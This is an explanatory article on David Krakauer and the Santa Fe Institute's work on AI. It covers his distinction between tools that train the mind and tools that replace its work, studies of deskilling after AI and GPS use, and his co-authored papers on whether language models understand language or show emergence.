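# David Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute and artificial intelligence

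## Krakauer's path to the presidency and the institute's work on AI

David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), a nonprofit research centre in New Mexico. SFI works on complexity science, the study of systems of many interacting, adapting parts, such as brains, economies and societies. Krakauer also writes and speaks about artificial intelligence. He argues that some tools train the mind while others replace its work, and that the skill of current AI systems does not prove that they are intelligent. He considers people's dependence on AI a more pressing danger than a hostile machine.

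A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Its developers then usually train it further to be useful. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in most fields.

Krakauer came to these subjects from biology, where he studies how information processing evolved in genes, cells, animal behaviour and society. In SFI's announcement of his appointment as president, carried by Newswise, he described the question behind his research as the origin of intelligence in the universe. If AI is treated as a recent candidate in that history, his comparisons of earlier forms of intelligence give him some standing to judge whether it belongs among them. They give him no particular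 advantage in forecasting what next year's models will do. His work on AI also has a larger audience because he is SFI's president and because he wrote two papers about language models with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since her doctoral research in the 1980s.

### An institute without departments

SFI was founded in 1984. Its founders, including the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, disliked the growing specialization of science and wanted a place for work that crossed fields. They gave it no tenured posts, a small resident faculty and many visitors. According to an SFI job notice, the institute has on average 12 resident faculty, 17 postdoctoral fellows, more than 100 external faculty and about 1,000 visitors a year, with no formal programmes or departments and no laboratories. Most of the research is theoretical or computational.

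Complexity scientists look for structure that different systems share. An ant colony, an immune system and a market all solve problems without a central planner, and these scientists would like one body of mathematics that covers all of them. In the 2015 release, Krakauer said that many adaptive systems share an underlying formal structure, which researchers can describe through the energy and information that flow in them. He also said there is nothing mysterious about "emergence", a word that becomes important in his later papers on language models. To speak of emergence, he said, is to look for the simplicity that generates surprising complexity.

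The Santa Fe Institute's structure makes it hard to attribute a single view of AI to it. External faculty outnumber resident faculty by more than eight to one and hold their main jobs elsewhere, some at technology companies. The institute also has no AI department.

### From Oxford to the presidency

Krakauer earned degrees in biology and computer science at the University of London and a doctorate in evolutionary theory at Oxford in 1995. According to Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' biography, *Professor David Krakauer*, he stayed at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow and two years later became a Wellcome Research Fellow in mathematical biology and a lecturer at Pembroke College. In 1999 he moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he was also a visiting professor of evolution at Princeton University. He joined SFI as a professor in 2002 and became chair of the faculty in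 2009.

In autumn 2011 he left to become the first permanent director of the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, an interdisciplinary research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He tried to loosen the usual separation between university disciplines, and also co-directed the university's Center for Complexity and Collective Computation.

In its advertisement for what it called an uncommon leader, the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) said that Jeremy (Jerry) Sabloff, its president since 2009, planned to retire in August 2015 after two three-year terms. The search took 18 months and ended with the choice of Krakauer, who had spent nine years on SFI's own faculty. Michael Mauboussin, the chairman of the board, wrote that the choice was "not a casual nod bred by familiarity". He cited Krakauer's experience as a leader, his breadth and rigour, and his energy. He also argued that a surge in data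 and the spread of distributed networks had made research across disciplines more valuable than before.

Neither Mauboussin's message nor the longer release mentions artificial intelligence. In the release, Krakauer's examples of problems that needed SFI were economies, technology, energy and the environment, and how each adapts to changes in the others. The board hired a theorist of complex systems, whose public role as a commentator on AI developed during his presidency.

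Krakauer became SFI's seventh president on 1 August 2015; George Cowan was the first. Jessica Flack, his partner and frequent scientific collaborator, joined SFI as a professor at the same time. That week Krakauer told a local newspaper that it was rare to get a chance "to break the rules, to experiment" (quoted in Santa Fe Institute, 2015). SFI Press' undated page *David C. Krakauer* still lists him as president and as editor in chief of the press. The page announces the final volume of a book series that began in 2024, so it probably dates from that year or later.

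### AI as one case of intelligence

SFI was doing research close to AI long before Krakauer ran the institute. Mitchell's *Curriculum Vita* lists her as director of SFI's Adaptive Computation Program for seven years from 1992. Her work in that period centred on genetic algorithms, programs that improve candidate solutions by imitating mutation and natural selection. She returned as a full professor in 2020, and much of SFI's work on AI under Krakauer has involved her.

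In October 2018 Mitchell organized a three-day workshop at SFI, "Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning", with the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song. It had a small budget of $20,000 from the US National Science Foundation and $12,000 from the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*. Mitchell recounts that the organizers sent participants questions ahead of the meeting, including one about the mechanisms by which humans and other natural systems extract meaning from data. The wording of that question is typical of SFI because it starts from what living things do and brings in machines afterwards for comparison.

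From 2020 to 2022 the NSF gave $499,918 to a much larger project, "Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems", which Mitchell led with Melanie Moses of the University of New Mexico. The Santa Fe Institute lists Krakauer as one of eleven collaborators, along with Flack and the psychologist Alison Gopnik. The project's themes included concept formation, analogy, collective intelligence and how intelligent systems develop over a lifetime. It held six workshops between March 2021 and April 2022.

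The organizers of the opening workshop asked speakers how they define "intelligence", or "intelligences", and which features of behaviour call for the idea at all. They did not expect agreement. In the meeting description, the Santa Fe Institute's *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, they noted the "extremely diverse perspectives" within SFI's own community. The report that Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell wrote afterwards, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), summarizes each speaker's understanding of intelligence and then identifies common themes.

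On its page for the project, the Santa Fe Institute argued that engineers had taken some of their best ideas from nature, including neural networks, evolutionary computation, and methods modelled on ant colonies and markets. But they often worked from an outdated and shallow picture of how the natural systems operate. A better science of natural intelligence should therefore lead to better machines and better measures of their performance, which would include robustness to noise and adaptability to new problems as well as speed and accuracy.

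The argument about better machines has not held up well. SFI wrote that weak foundations were inhibiting progress at the frontiers of AI, and that the best systems remained far below people on many core abilities. AI advanced even though nobody had settled what intelligence is. By October 2026 the cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo, one of SFI's external professors, was describing machines that prove theorems once thought to lie "at the absolute outer edge of human possibility". The argument about measurement has held up better, because knowing what a high score means matters more the faster systems improve. Mitchell still makes that argument in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she discusses why AI does not think or reason as people do, and how researchers might measure machine cognition better.

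### Two meetings in 2026

A working group that met at SFI from 31 March to 2 April 2026 also focused on measurement. Mitchell organized it with John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who has written with both Mitchell and David Krakauer. The meeting was one of six in a project on the nature of intelligence, funded by a gift from Daniel Tierney, an SFI trustee.

The participants examined how AI companies define AGI, whether those definitions are coherent, and how far they overlap with what cognitive scientists study. Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) criticizes companies for treating intelligence as divisible into small tasks and tracking progress on benchmarks, some of which borrow the logic of IQ tests. Cognitive scientists have largely given up on a single measure of that kind and prefer comparative experiments. People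 also learn from one another, work out how tasks fit together and act on the physical world, and a list of tasks captures little of this. Mitchell said that benchmark results often fail to hold up in real use. John Krakauer said that art and science are hard to turn into tasks because they are open-ended and driven by curiosity.

Mitchell's objection is an empirical claim about particular systems, and better systems could make it false. No benchmark score would refute John Krakauer's objection, but for that reason it is harder to say what evidence would count against it. The group did not agree on everything. Mitchell reported modest common ground, which was that the idea of intelligence in many discussions of AGI is not necessarily the one that people who study natural intelligence focus on.

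Five months later, on 17 and 18 September, another SFI working group met on a different topic, "Symbiogenesis in the Age of Machine Intelligence". Symbiogenesis is the merging of separate organisms into a new form of life. The complex cells of plants and animals arose when one simple cell came to live inside another. SFI's account of the meeting, *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, also counts the joining of single cells into many-celled bodies as symbiogenesis. The organizers wanted an alternative to the usual stories, in which AI either dominates people or serves them as a tool. In their view, AI might become part of us "in some sense", as the sociologist James Evans put it. They justified borrowing the idea from biology by pointing to qualities that AI systems share with living ones, among which they listed learning and agency.

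The analogy is weak in one respect. Mitochondria, the descendants of the engulfed cell, pass from one generation to the next with their host, so the two prosper or die out together. A person and an AI service have no such bond. A company owns the service, can change it overnight, and may profit from an arrangement that does its customers little good. The analogy also fits poorly with David Krakauer's own way of judging tools, by what users can do after the tool is gone, because nobody applies that test to a cell and its mitochondria.

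Evans called the approach promising, but he was an organizer, and Google paid part of the cost. Two of the other organizers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan, work at Google. SFI listed the remaining organizer, the theorist Benjamin Bratton, under the University of California, San Diego, but he is also a visiting researcher at Google. The idea may still be right, but these connections are a reason to wait for the group's planned position paper and for the research it hopes to do on "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

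Six days after the meeting closed, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) extended this idea in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, published on the website of Google DeepMind's new institute. They suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, much as earlier major advances in the history of life were social. The task would then be to govern such a network and live within it.

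The clearest split among SFI's researchers is over AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Bratton treat it as something that may well arrive, and discuss what form it would take. Mitchell and John Krakauer doubt that the term is clear enough for anyone to recognize AGI if it arrived. Both pairs regard intelligence as social and distrust the picture of a single all-purpose mind. They disagree about whether a network of language models could have the kind of social intelligence that people have, or only produce similar output.

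### The president's voice and the institute's

SFI's news items mix the institute's own statements with those of its researchers. SFI itself wrote in April 2026 that AGI has no agreed definition and that the companies' notion of intelligence is too narrow. The sharper judgements were attributed to Mitchell and John Krakauer. The April group discussed threats ranging from disinformation to AI systems with their own desires and goals. SFI described the latter as speculative, but it reported no conclusion about how likely or serious any of the threats are. SFI did not commit to a date for AGI or a policy on it in either of the 2026 items, and the position papers in preparation belong to the working groups.

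On 19 November 2026, the same day that SFI published its account of the symbiosis meeting, David Krakauer and Christopher Kempes published an essay, *Science After Super Intelligence*, in the popular science magazine Nautilus. They suppose for the sake of argument that a superintelligence arrives, and ask what would be left for scientists to do. They answer that a great deal would be left, because science is meant to produce understanding as well as useful results, and people would still have to learn what the machine knew.

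That answer assumes that people could learn it, and another SFI group has begun to study whether they can. From 13 to 15 October 2026, DeDeo and colleagues brought together mathematicians, philosophers, and cognitive and computer scientists. The John Templeton Foundation partly funded the meeting. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Proofs and reasons*, the group is studying what happens in the mind when someone understands a proof, and how far people will be able to follow the proofs that machines now produce. Two more meetings are to follow.

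## Tools that train the mind and tools that replace its work

Krakauer set out his view of what tools do to human thinking in a Nautilus essay of 6 September 2016, a year into his presidency of the Santa Fe Institute and ten years before its meeting on machine proofs. In its notice of the essay, the institute contrasted the long human tradition of using tools to strengthen thought with a "perhaps darker tendency" to let the tools do the thinking.

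The essay is about cognitive artifacts, human-made aids to thinking such as number systems, maps and calculators. *Cognitive Artifacts* (Giardino, 2025) traces the term to the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who in 1991 defined them as devices "designed to maintain, display, or operate upon information" in order to represent something.

Krakauer's main example was the astrolabe, an astronomical instrument that Chaucer described in a treatise for his son in 1391. It stored information, helped users search it and performed calculations, and sailors carried one in place of libraries, charts and mathematicians. Other tools do mainly one of these jobs. Rhymes and lists help people remember, a chessboard helps a player search through possible moves, and a slide rule calculates. Krakauer noted that phone apps still do the same three jobs. He therefore distinguished the tools that worry him from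 the older ones by their effect on the user.

### Taking the tool away

Krakauer calls an aid a complementary cognitive artifact if it leaves its user more able even after it is gone. It is a competitive cognitive artifact if the user is then no better off, or worse. This amounts to comparing two measurements of the same person. Let U₀ be how well the person does a task unaided before ever using the tool, and U₁ how well they do it unaided after a period of use, once the tool is gone:

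- complementary: U₁ > U₀
- competitive: U₁ ≤ U₀

Both kinds of tool improve performance while they are being used, so the distinction does not depend on that performance. The second line covers two different outcomes, skill that stays the same and skill that declines, and the difference is important for the experiments.

Two months after the essay, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris (2016) discussed the examples with Krakauer in *Complexity & Stupidity*. A beginner on the abacus moves beads by hand. An expert can calculate by moving imaginary beads, so U₁ is well above U₀. Krakauer said that as people improve, the work shifts from language-like areas of the brain to visual and spatial ones.

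Arabic numerals pass the test in the same way. Anyone who has learned the method can multiply 12 by 4 without paper by multiplying 2 by 4 and 10 by 4 and adding the results. Roman numerals such as XII and IV have no such column-by-column procedure. Krakauer exaggerated when he said that Europeans could not multiply or divide for much of their history, because they calculated on counting boards, a form of abacus.

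Someone who studies a map can memorize it and learn streets they have never walked, drawing on the surveys of thousands of other people. GPS gives drivers the next turn without requiring them to picture the city. When it fails, they know the city no better than before and may have lost the habit of finding their way. A calculator lets people do long division quickly, but Krakauer suspected that many users have forgotten how to do it themselves.

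The philosopher John Danaher offered a reason for the difference in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An abacus shows its procedure, so a user can learn to carry it out mentally. A calculator gives the product of 1,237 and 456 without showing the steps, so the user has no procedure to learn from it.

### Spillover and the disclaimer

Krakauer argues that losing the ability to read maps would matter even if GPS always worked, because mental skills are connected. He told Harris that skill with an abacus also improves language and geometric reasoning, and that there is no "firewall" around arithmetic. By the same logic, people who give up maps become worse at other spatial reasoning, and perhaps at reasoning about ideas, since he thinks people imagine a path between two ideas much as they imagine a path between two places. He also said that Einstein and the architect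 Frank Lloyd Wright both credited some of their later intuitions to playing with wooden cubes as children.

Much of the argument depends on this spillover claim. If it is true, losing a skill harms people even while the tool is working perfectly, rather than only when it breaks. Krakauer said he would "strongly claim" that the debate should be about this, but he supported it with examples and memoirs and named no study.

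He also told Harris, "I'm not making a normative recommendation here", and said he did not want to take away people's phones and force them to do long division. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which he compared the users of recommendation software to Homer's Lotus Eaters, who lost all wish to go home. Soon afterwards in the same interview, he described the mark that competitive tools leave on the brain as "arguably negative". Harris replied that the norms "come flooding in" as soon as one discusses such changes. Krakauer agreed that some ways of doing things are better than others, but said he had no general answer.

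One can reconcile most of this, because the two categories describe only what a tool does to skill. Judging the tool also depends on how reliable it is, how much the skill matters and how widely the skill would be lost. Krakauer reasoned this way about the car. He classed it as competitive because it leaves people unfit, but thought society had accepted it because it is so useful. In the essay, he mostly left out these other considerations.

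### Danaher's reconstruction and objections

IEET published Danaher's attempt to put the argument into steps:

1. It is good for us to create and use complementary artifacts, and bad, or possibly bad, to create and use competitive ones.
2. We are creating more and more competitive ones.
3. So we are creating a world that will be, or could be, bad for us.

Danaher admitted that this was vague and blamed Krakauer's account. The harm seems to lie in dependence, which weakens people's control over their own lives. But Krakauer did not explain whether every competitive tool does some of this harm or whether the harm starts only when there are enough of them. Danaher assumed a threshold, reasoning that people should be happy to hand over some tasks.

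Danaher also thought that two categories were too few, and suspected that tools fall on a spectrum. The inequality allows for this, since the gap between U₁ and U₀ may be large or small. His notepad and pen are harder to classify. He thinks much better with them than without, but they do not think for him, and he does not expect to outgrow them. He compared Krakauer's complementary tools to training wheels on a bicycle and wanted a separate class for tools like the notepad. *Varieties of Artifacts* (Heersmink, 2021) draws a similar line between temporary supports, such as an abacus, and more permanent ones, such as a digital calendar.

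Krakauer could reply that years of working on paper probably make people better at thinking without it, which would make the notepad complementary. That is plausible, but it is a guess. If it is false, the test would put the notepad in the same class as GPS, which seems wrong, so Danaher has the stronger argument.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, but hardly anyone now regrets its invention. The fantasy novelist R. Scott Bakker, whom Danaher quotes, argued that writing transformed the "cognitive ecology", the setting in which people do mental work, in ways Plato could not have foreseen. In his view, Krakauer is no better placed to foresee what AI will do, so Krakauer's distinction has "no reliable evaluative force".

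Norman had already pointed out in 1991 that a to-do list replaces remembering with three other tasks: writing the list, keeping it and looking at it. It does not enlarge anyone's memory. A researcher who measured only a person's memory before and after they used the list would miss whatever they did with the effort saved.

This seriously weakens the test as a measure of whether a tool is good for people overall. Danaher's best reply is that one good outcome does not guarantee another. After the invention of writing, people could move into plenty of other mental work, but if machines become better than people at all of it, there may be none left to move into. The theorem-proving systems that DeDeo described in 2026 make that possibility less remote than it was when Danaher wrote. Danaher added that uncertainty is a reason to weigh the trade-offs carefully, not a reason to embrace the technology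 regardless.

He also thought that narrower arguments survive Bakker's objection. The philosopher Evan Selinger holds that some acts have value because a person is present and performing them, so a loving message loses something if an app writes it. But the message would lose this value even if the sender's skill at writing messages never declined, so the argument does not help Krakauer much.

### The tool or the way people use it

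Krakauer speaks of the abacus and GPS as if each belonged to one category by nature. Fasoli (2017), in *Substitutive, Complementary and Constitutive Cognitive Artifacts*, gives good reasons for and against this view. He calls GPS "substitutive" because its user mainly has to tell left from right, whereas a map reader has to match the map to the streets. But he also imagines a traveller who still navigates, memorizing the route beforehand and glancing at the GPS once or twice to check it. Similarly, a shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home will probably remember more items than one who never wrote a list.

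Fasoli still classifies each tool by its normal job, because people tend to let a tool do as much as it can. This is reasonable for GPS but works less well for a chatbot, which can give the answer, offer a hint or set a quiz, depending on what its user asks and how its developer has set it up. Even ordinary software can teach its users something. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) cites the researchers Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who argue that people who master Photoshop absorb principles of image manipulation. It seems better to apply Krakauer's labels to a particular use of a tool than to the tool alone.

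Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this directly in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by giving students the same model in two forms. They worked with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutoring version, which was given the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

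During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books alone, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group (0.054 below the books-only average of 0.321, on a scale from 0 to 1), while the tutor group did about as well as the books-only group. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better.

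Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" But the chatbot was wrong about half the time, so its errors might have lowered their exam scores instead. The researchers' regression allows a rough check. For problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 0.035, or about two-thirds of the total loss, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so a modern chatbot could do less harm because it misleads students less, or more harm because they rely on it more.

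The experiment also shows a flaw in the before-and-after test. Students in the plain chatbot group may well have known more after the session than before it, since a teacher had just gone over the topic. The chatbot would then count as complementary under the inequality, even though it hindered their learning. For people who are still learning, it is more useful to compare what they learned with the tool to what they would have learned without it. By that measure, the tutor did no harm, but it trained students no better than a textbook did.

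Other trials have found more favorable results for AI. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to mathematics problems with no hints, hints by human tutors or hints by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the gains from the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. The control group was easier to outperform than the one in Turkey, which had notes and a textbook. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, likewise attributes the educational value of AI less to the model than to the rules around it, such as a ban on supplying answers.

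A newer set of experiments, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), extends the evidence of harm from mathematics to reading. One group did reading-comprehension problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers removed for the last three problems, while a control group worked alone throughout. Among the 168 people who remained after exclusions, the AI group solved 76% of the last three problems and the control group solved 89%.

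The AI group also skipped more problems, 8% on average, and the researchers concluded that AI help reduces persistence as well as performance. Giving up more easily cannot fully explain the group's lower score, because it would have reached only about 84% even if it had correctly answered every problem it skipped. But the test came right after the help stopped, when people may still have been adjusting, so a drop within that one sitting is weak evidence of a permanent loss of skill.

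### GPS and the evidence for spillover

Studies of GPS cover years of use but are observational. For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers about their lifetime GPS use and tested them on virtual navigation tasks. Those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later and again linked heavier use to worse spatial memory.

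The retest is better evidence than the first comparison because it follows the same people over time, as Krakauer's test requires. But it included only thirteen people, and nobody assigned them to use GPS or avoid it. People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, and other factors, such as a change in health or routine, could affect both their GPS use and their memory.

The GPS research also comes closest to testing spillover. The 2024 paper *How is GPS used?* reviews studies that link dependence on GPS to other abilities. Ruginski and colleagues found that heavier users did worse at mental rotation (turning an object around in the imagination) and at picturing a scene from another position. In their statistical model, these weaknesses accounted for heavier users' difficulty in learning the layout of new places.

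Krakauer would predict this pattern, but it might also arise because people with weak spatial abilities rely on GPS more. Both abilities are also closely related to navigation, unlike the language skills that he credits to the abacus. The classroom and reading experiments do not address this question, because they tested people on the same kind of work that the AI had helped with. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use maps or GPS for some months and then give them problems unrelated to navigation.

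### Doctors after routine use of AI

Colonoscopy is a harder test, because the doctors are experts and the stakes are high. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen, with the software on some days and off on others. It compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

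Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which detection rose by 8.1 points while AI was in use. Together, the two results look like the effects of a harmful competitive artifact, which improves performance while in use and leaves people worse at the task without it.

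But the study was not randomized, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so busier doctors may have been less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish study as the only direct evidence on the question and lists seasonal variation and a changing mix of patients as other possible causes.

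A Norwegian trial from June 2026 provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. This is almost exactly Krakauer's comparison. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

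| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, which would have made the software complementary in Krakauer's terms. By his definition it was competitive, because the doctors ended up no better than they began. But they ended up no worse either, so it is odd to use the same word for this result and the Polish one.

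Both studies may be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the software is gone. That would be reassuring about the doctors' underlying skill, but patients examined on days when the software is off could still receive worse examinations.

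The Norwegian result is also less certain for the beginners. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors in training would normally improve over that time. A flat result could therefore mean that the software did them no harm, or that it prevented some of the progress they would otherwise have made. The trial had no group of beginners who never used the software, so there is no way to tell which.

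## Papers on whether language models understand or are intelligent

A tool can strengthen or weaken its user's mind without being intelligent itself. To judge whether a machine is intelligent, Krakauer needs a definition that applies beyond people, and he gave one in his 2016 interview with Harris. He thought little of IQ tests, partly because they can't be given to an octopus, and used a Rubik's cube as his example instead.

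A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, only one of which is the solution. Someone who turned it at random once a second would need more than a trillion years on average to solve it. Krakauer uses this chance performance as his baseline. Someone who kept turning the same face would see only four positions and would never solve an ordinary scramble. Krakauer calls this stupidity, by which he means following a rule that does worse than chance, and doing it "with alacrity and enthusiasm". Someone who has learned a method can solve the cube from any position in 20 minutes or less, which Krakauer counts as intelligent behaviour.

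This definition compares the time a solver takes with the time chance would take, and ignores what goes on inside the solver. A cube-solving program and a calculator would both meet it. In a later paper, Krakauer and two co-authors add conditions to exclude the calculator.

### The debate over understanding

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described a split among AI researchers over whether language models understand language. The paper is now dated, since its examples are systems such as GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. Researchers who believed that the models do understand pointed to their fluent conversation and high scores on comprehension tests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, later an organizer of SFI's symbiosis meeting, wrote that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts".

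The other camp replied that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, because a model can connect a word like "tickle" only to other words, whereas a person connects it to a sensation. These researchers also warned of the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, in which people see understanding in any machine that uses even slightly humanlike language.

A 2022 survey asked language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed did not necessarily think any existing model understood language.

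The sceptics' best evidence came from a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life. The test-taker had to choose whether "grand theft auto is a felony" or "grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted that argument. A model called BERT did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When the group altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to about chance.

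BERT's case shows that a model can get a high score by using a shortcut, but not that every high score comes from one. The researchers revealed the shortcut with another behavioural test, without examining the network's internal workings.

Mitchell and Krakauer thought that human understanding rests on concepts, which they described as compact causal models. Their example was astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's many circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity. But they did not fully side with the sceptics, and asked whether enormous statistical models might produce abilities equivalent to understanding, and whether anyone should then still call the models' correlations "spurious". They concluded that AI had arguably created new modes of understanding. They expected large statistical models to do best on problems that require a lot of recorded knowledge, and people to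 do best where knowledge is scarce and causal mechanisms are strong.

### Why a jump in scores is not emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) examines the related claim that new abilities "emerge" as models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. In three-digit addition, a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

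Some of this jump may come from the scoring. Suppose each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p³, so scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to p of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Under these assumptions, digit accuracy rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size up to 13 billion parameters, then more slowly, by about 13 points per doubling.

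Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that several supposedly emergent abilities improve smoothly under scores that give partial credit. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that some jumps remain when the score is changed, including one in French-to-English translation. They also question whether partial credit suits arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Their survey also describes a later experiment by Zhao and colleagues that may partly reconcile the two sides. Zhao's team trained at least 200 networks of each size on simple counting and addition tasks. Near the threshold, each network tended either to succeed or to fail, while the chance of success rose smoothly with size.

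Krakauer and colleagues argue that a sudden jump in performance is neither sufficient nor necessary for emergence. A computer program may fail completely until the programmer adds the last loop, and nobody would call its sudden success emergence. They use the term for a reorganization of a system that allows a new, shorter description which still predicts its behaviour. For example, a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, are enough to predict how water flows, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Replacing the molecules with those quantities is called coarse-graining.

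One can write the idea in symbols. Let x be all the small-scale details, m a few summary variables that depend on x, and y what the system does next. Then m is a good coarse-graining if

P(y | m, x) ≈ P(y | m)

Someone who knows m gains almost nothing by also learning x. In a language model, x includes billions of parameters. Researchers who claim emergence have to find a much smaller m that still predicts what the model will do.

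Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more components produces a new internal organization with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new organization again allows a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better or more cheaply.
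- Novel bases: the system discovers a small "alphabet" of building blocks with which it can encode regularities.
- Generalization: abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

Emergence is harder to show in a language model than in a flowing liquid. Water molecules are simple and alike, and nobody trained them, so the liquid's patterns must come from their interactions. The paper calls such systems "knowledge-out". Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structured information from a complex environment and adjust each of their parts individually. A language model's impressive abilities may simply come from its training. The more information about the world that language already contains, the less surprising the model's success is, and the weaker the case for emergence. The paper therefore calls for evidence from inside the network.

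OthelloGPT is an example of what such evidence might look like. Researchers trained a network on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board, and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. This fits the formula well, because the current board and whose turn it is are enough to work out the legal moves without knowing the earlier moves. But Krakauer and colleagues would not say for certain that it was a case of emergence. Another group thought the internal model was closer to a large "bag of heuristics" than to a compact board, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. Krakauer and colleagues were more confident about a convolutional network, a type often used for images, whose internal encoding changed qualitatively as its performance improved.

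### More with more, and more with less

Even a proven case would establish only an emergent capability, meaning success at a task that relies on new coarse-grained structure inside the system. Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence as the use of such internal summaries to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, often by analogy. Physicists, for example, apply the inverse square law to gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator, which Krakauer had earlier classed as a competitive artifact, contains many efficient methods but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician does "more with less", whereas a system that gains abilities by adding ever more machinery does "more with more".

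People can also pass on a solution in a few words. In one study, monkeys and people learned pairs of symbols by trial and error, and a similar pattern of activity developed in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. People given spoken instructions could form the pattern within minutes. According to the paper, nobody had demonstrated this kind of reorganization in a language model as of 2025.

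They call emergent intelligence "as of yet, an unproven feature of LLMs" and see little reason to expect it from systems whose developers train them to do well on benchmarks, but they do not say that it is impossible. They also think that many of the models' capabilities are likely to exceed human ones, as calculators have long done in arithmetic. The paper does not rule out AGI in the sense of broad human-level capability, but Krakauer is sceptical that such capability would make a system intelligent.

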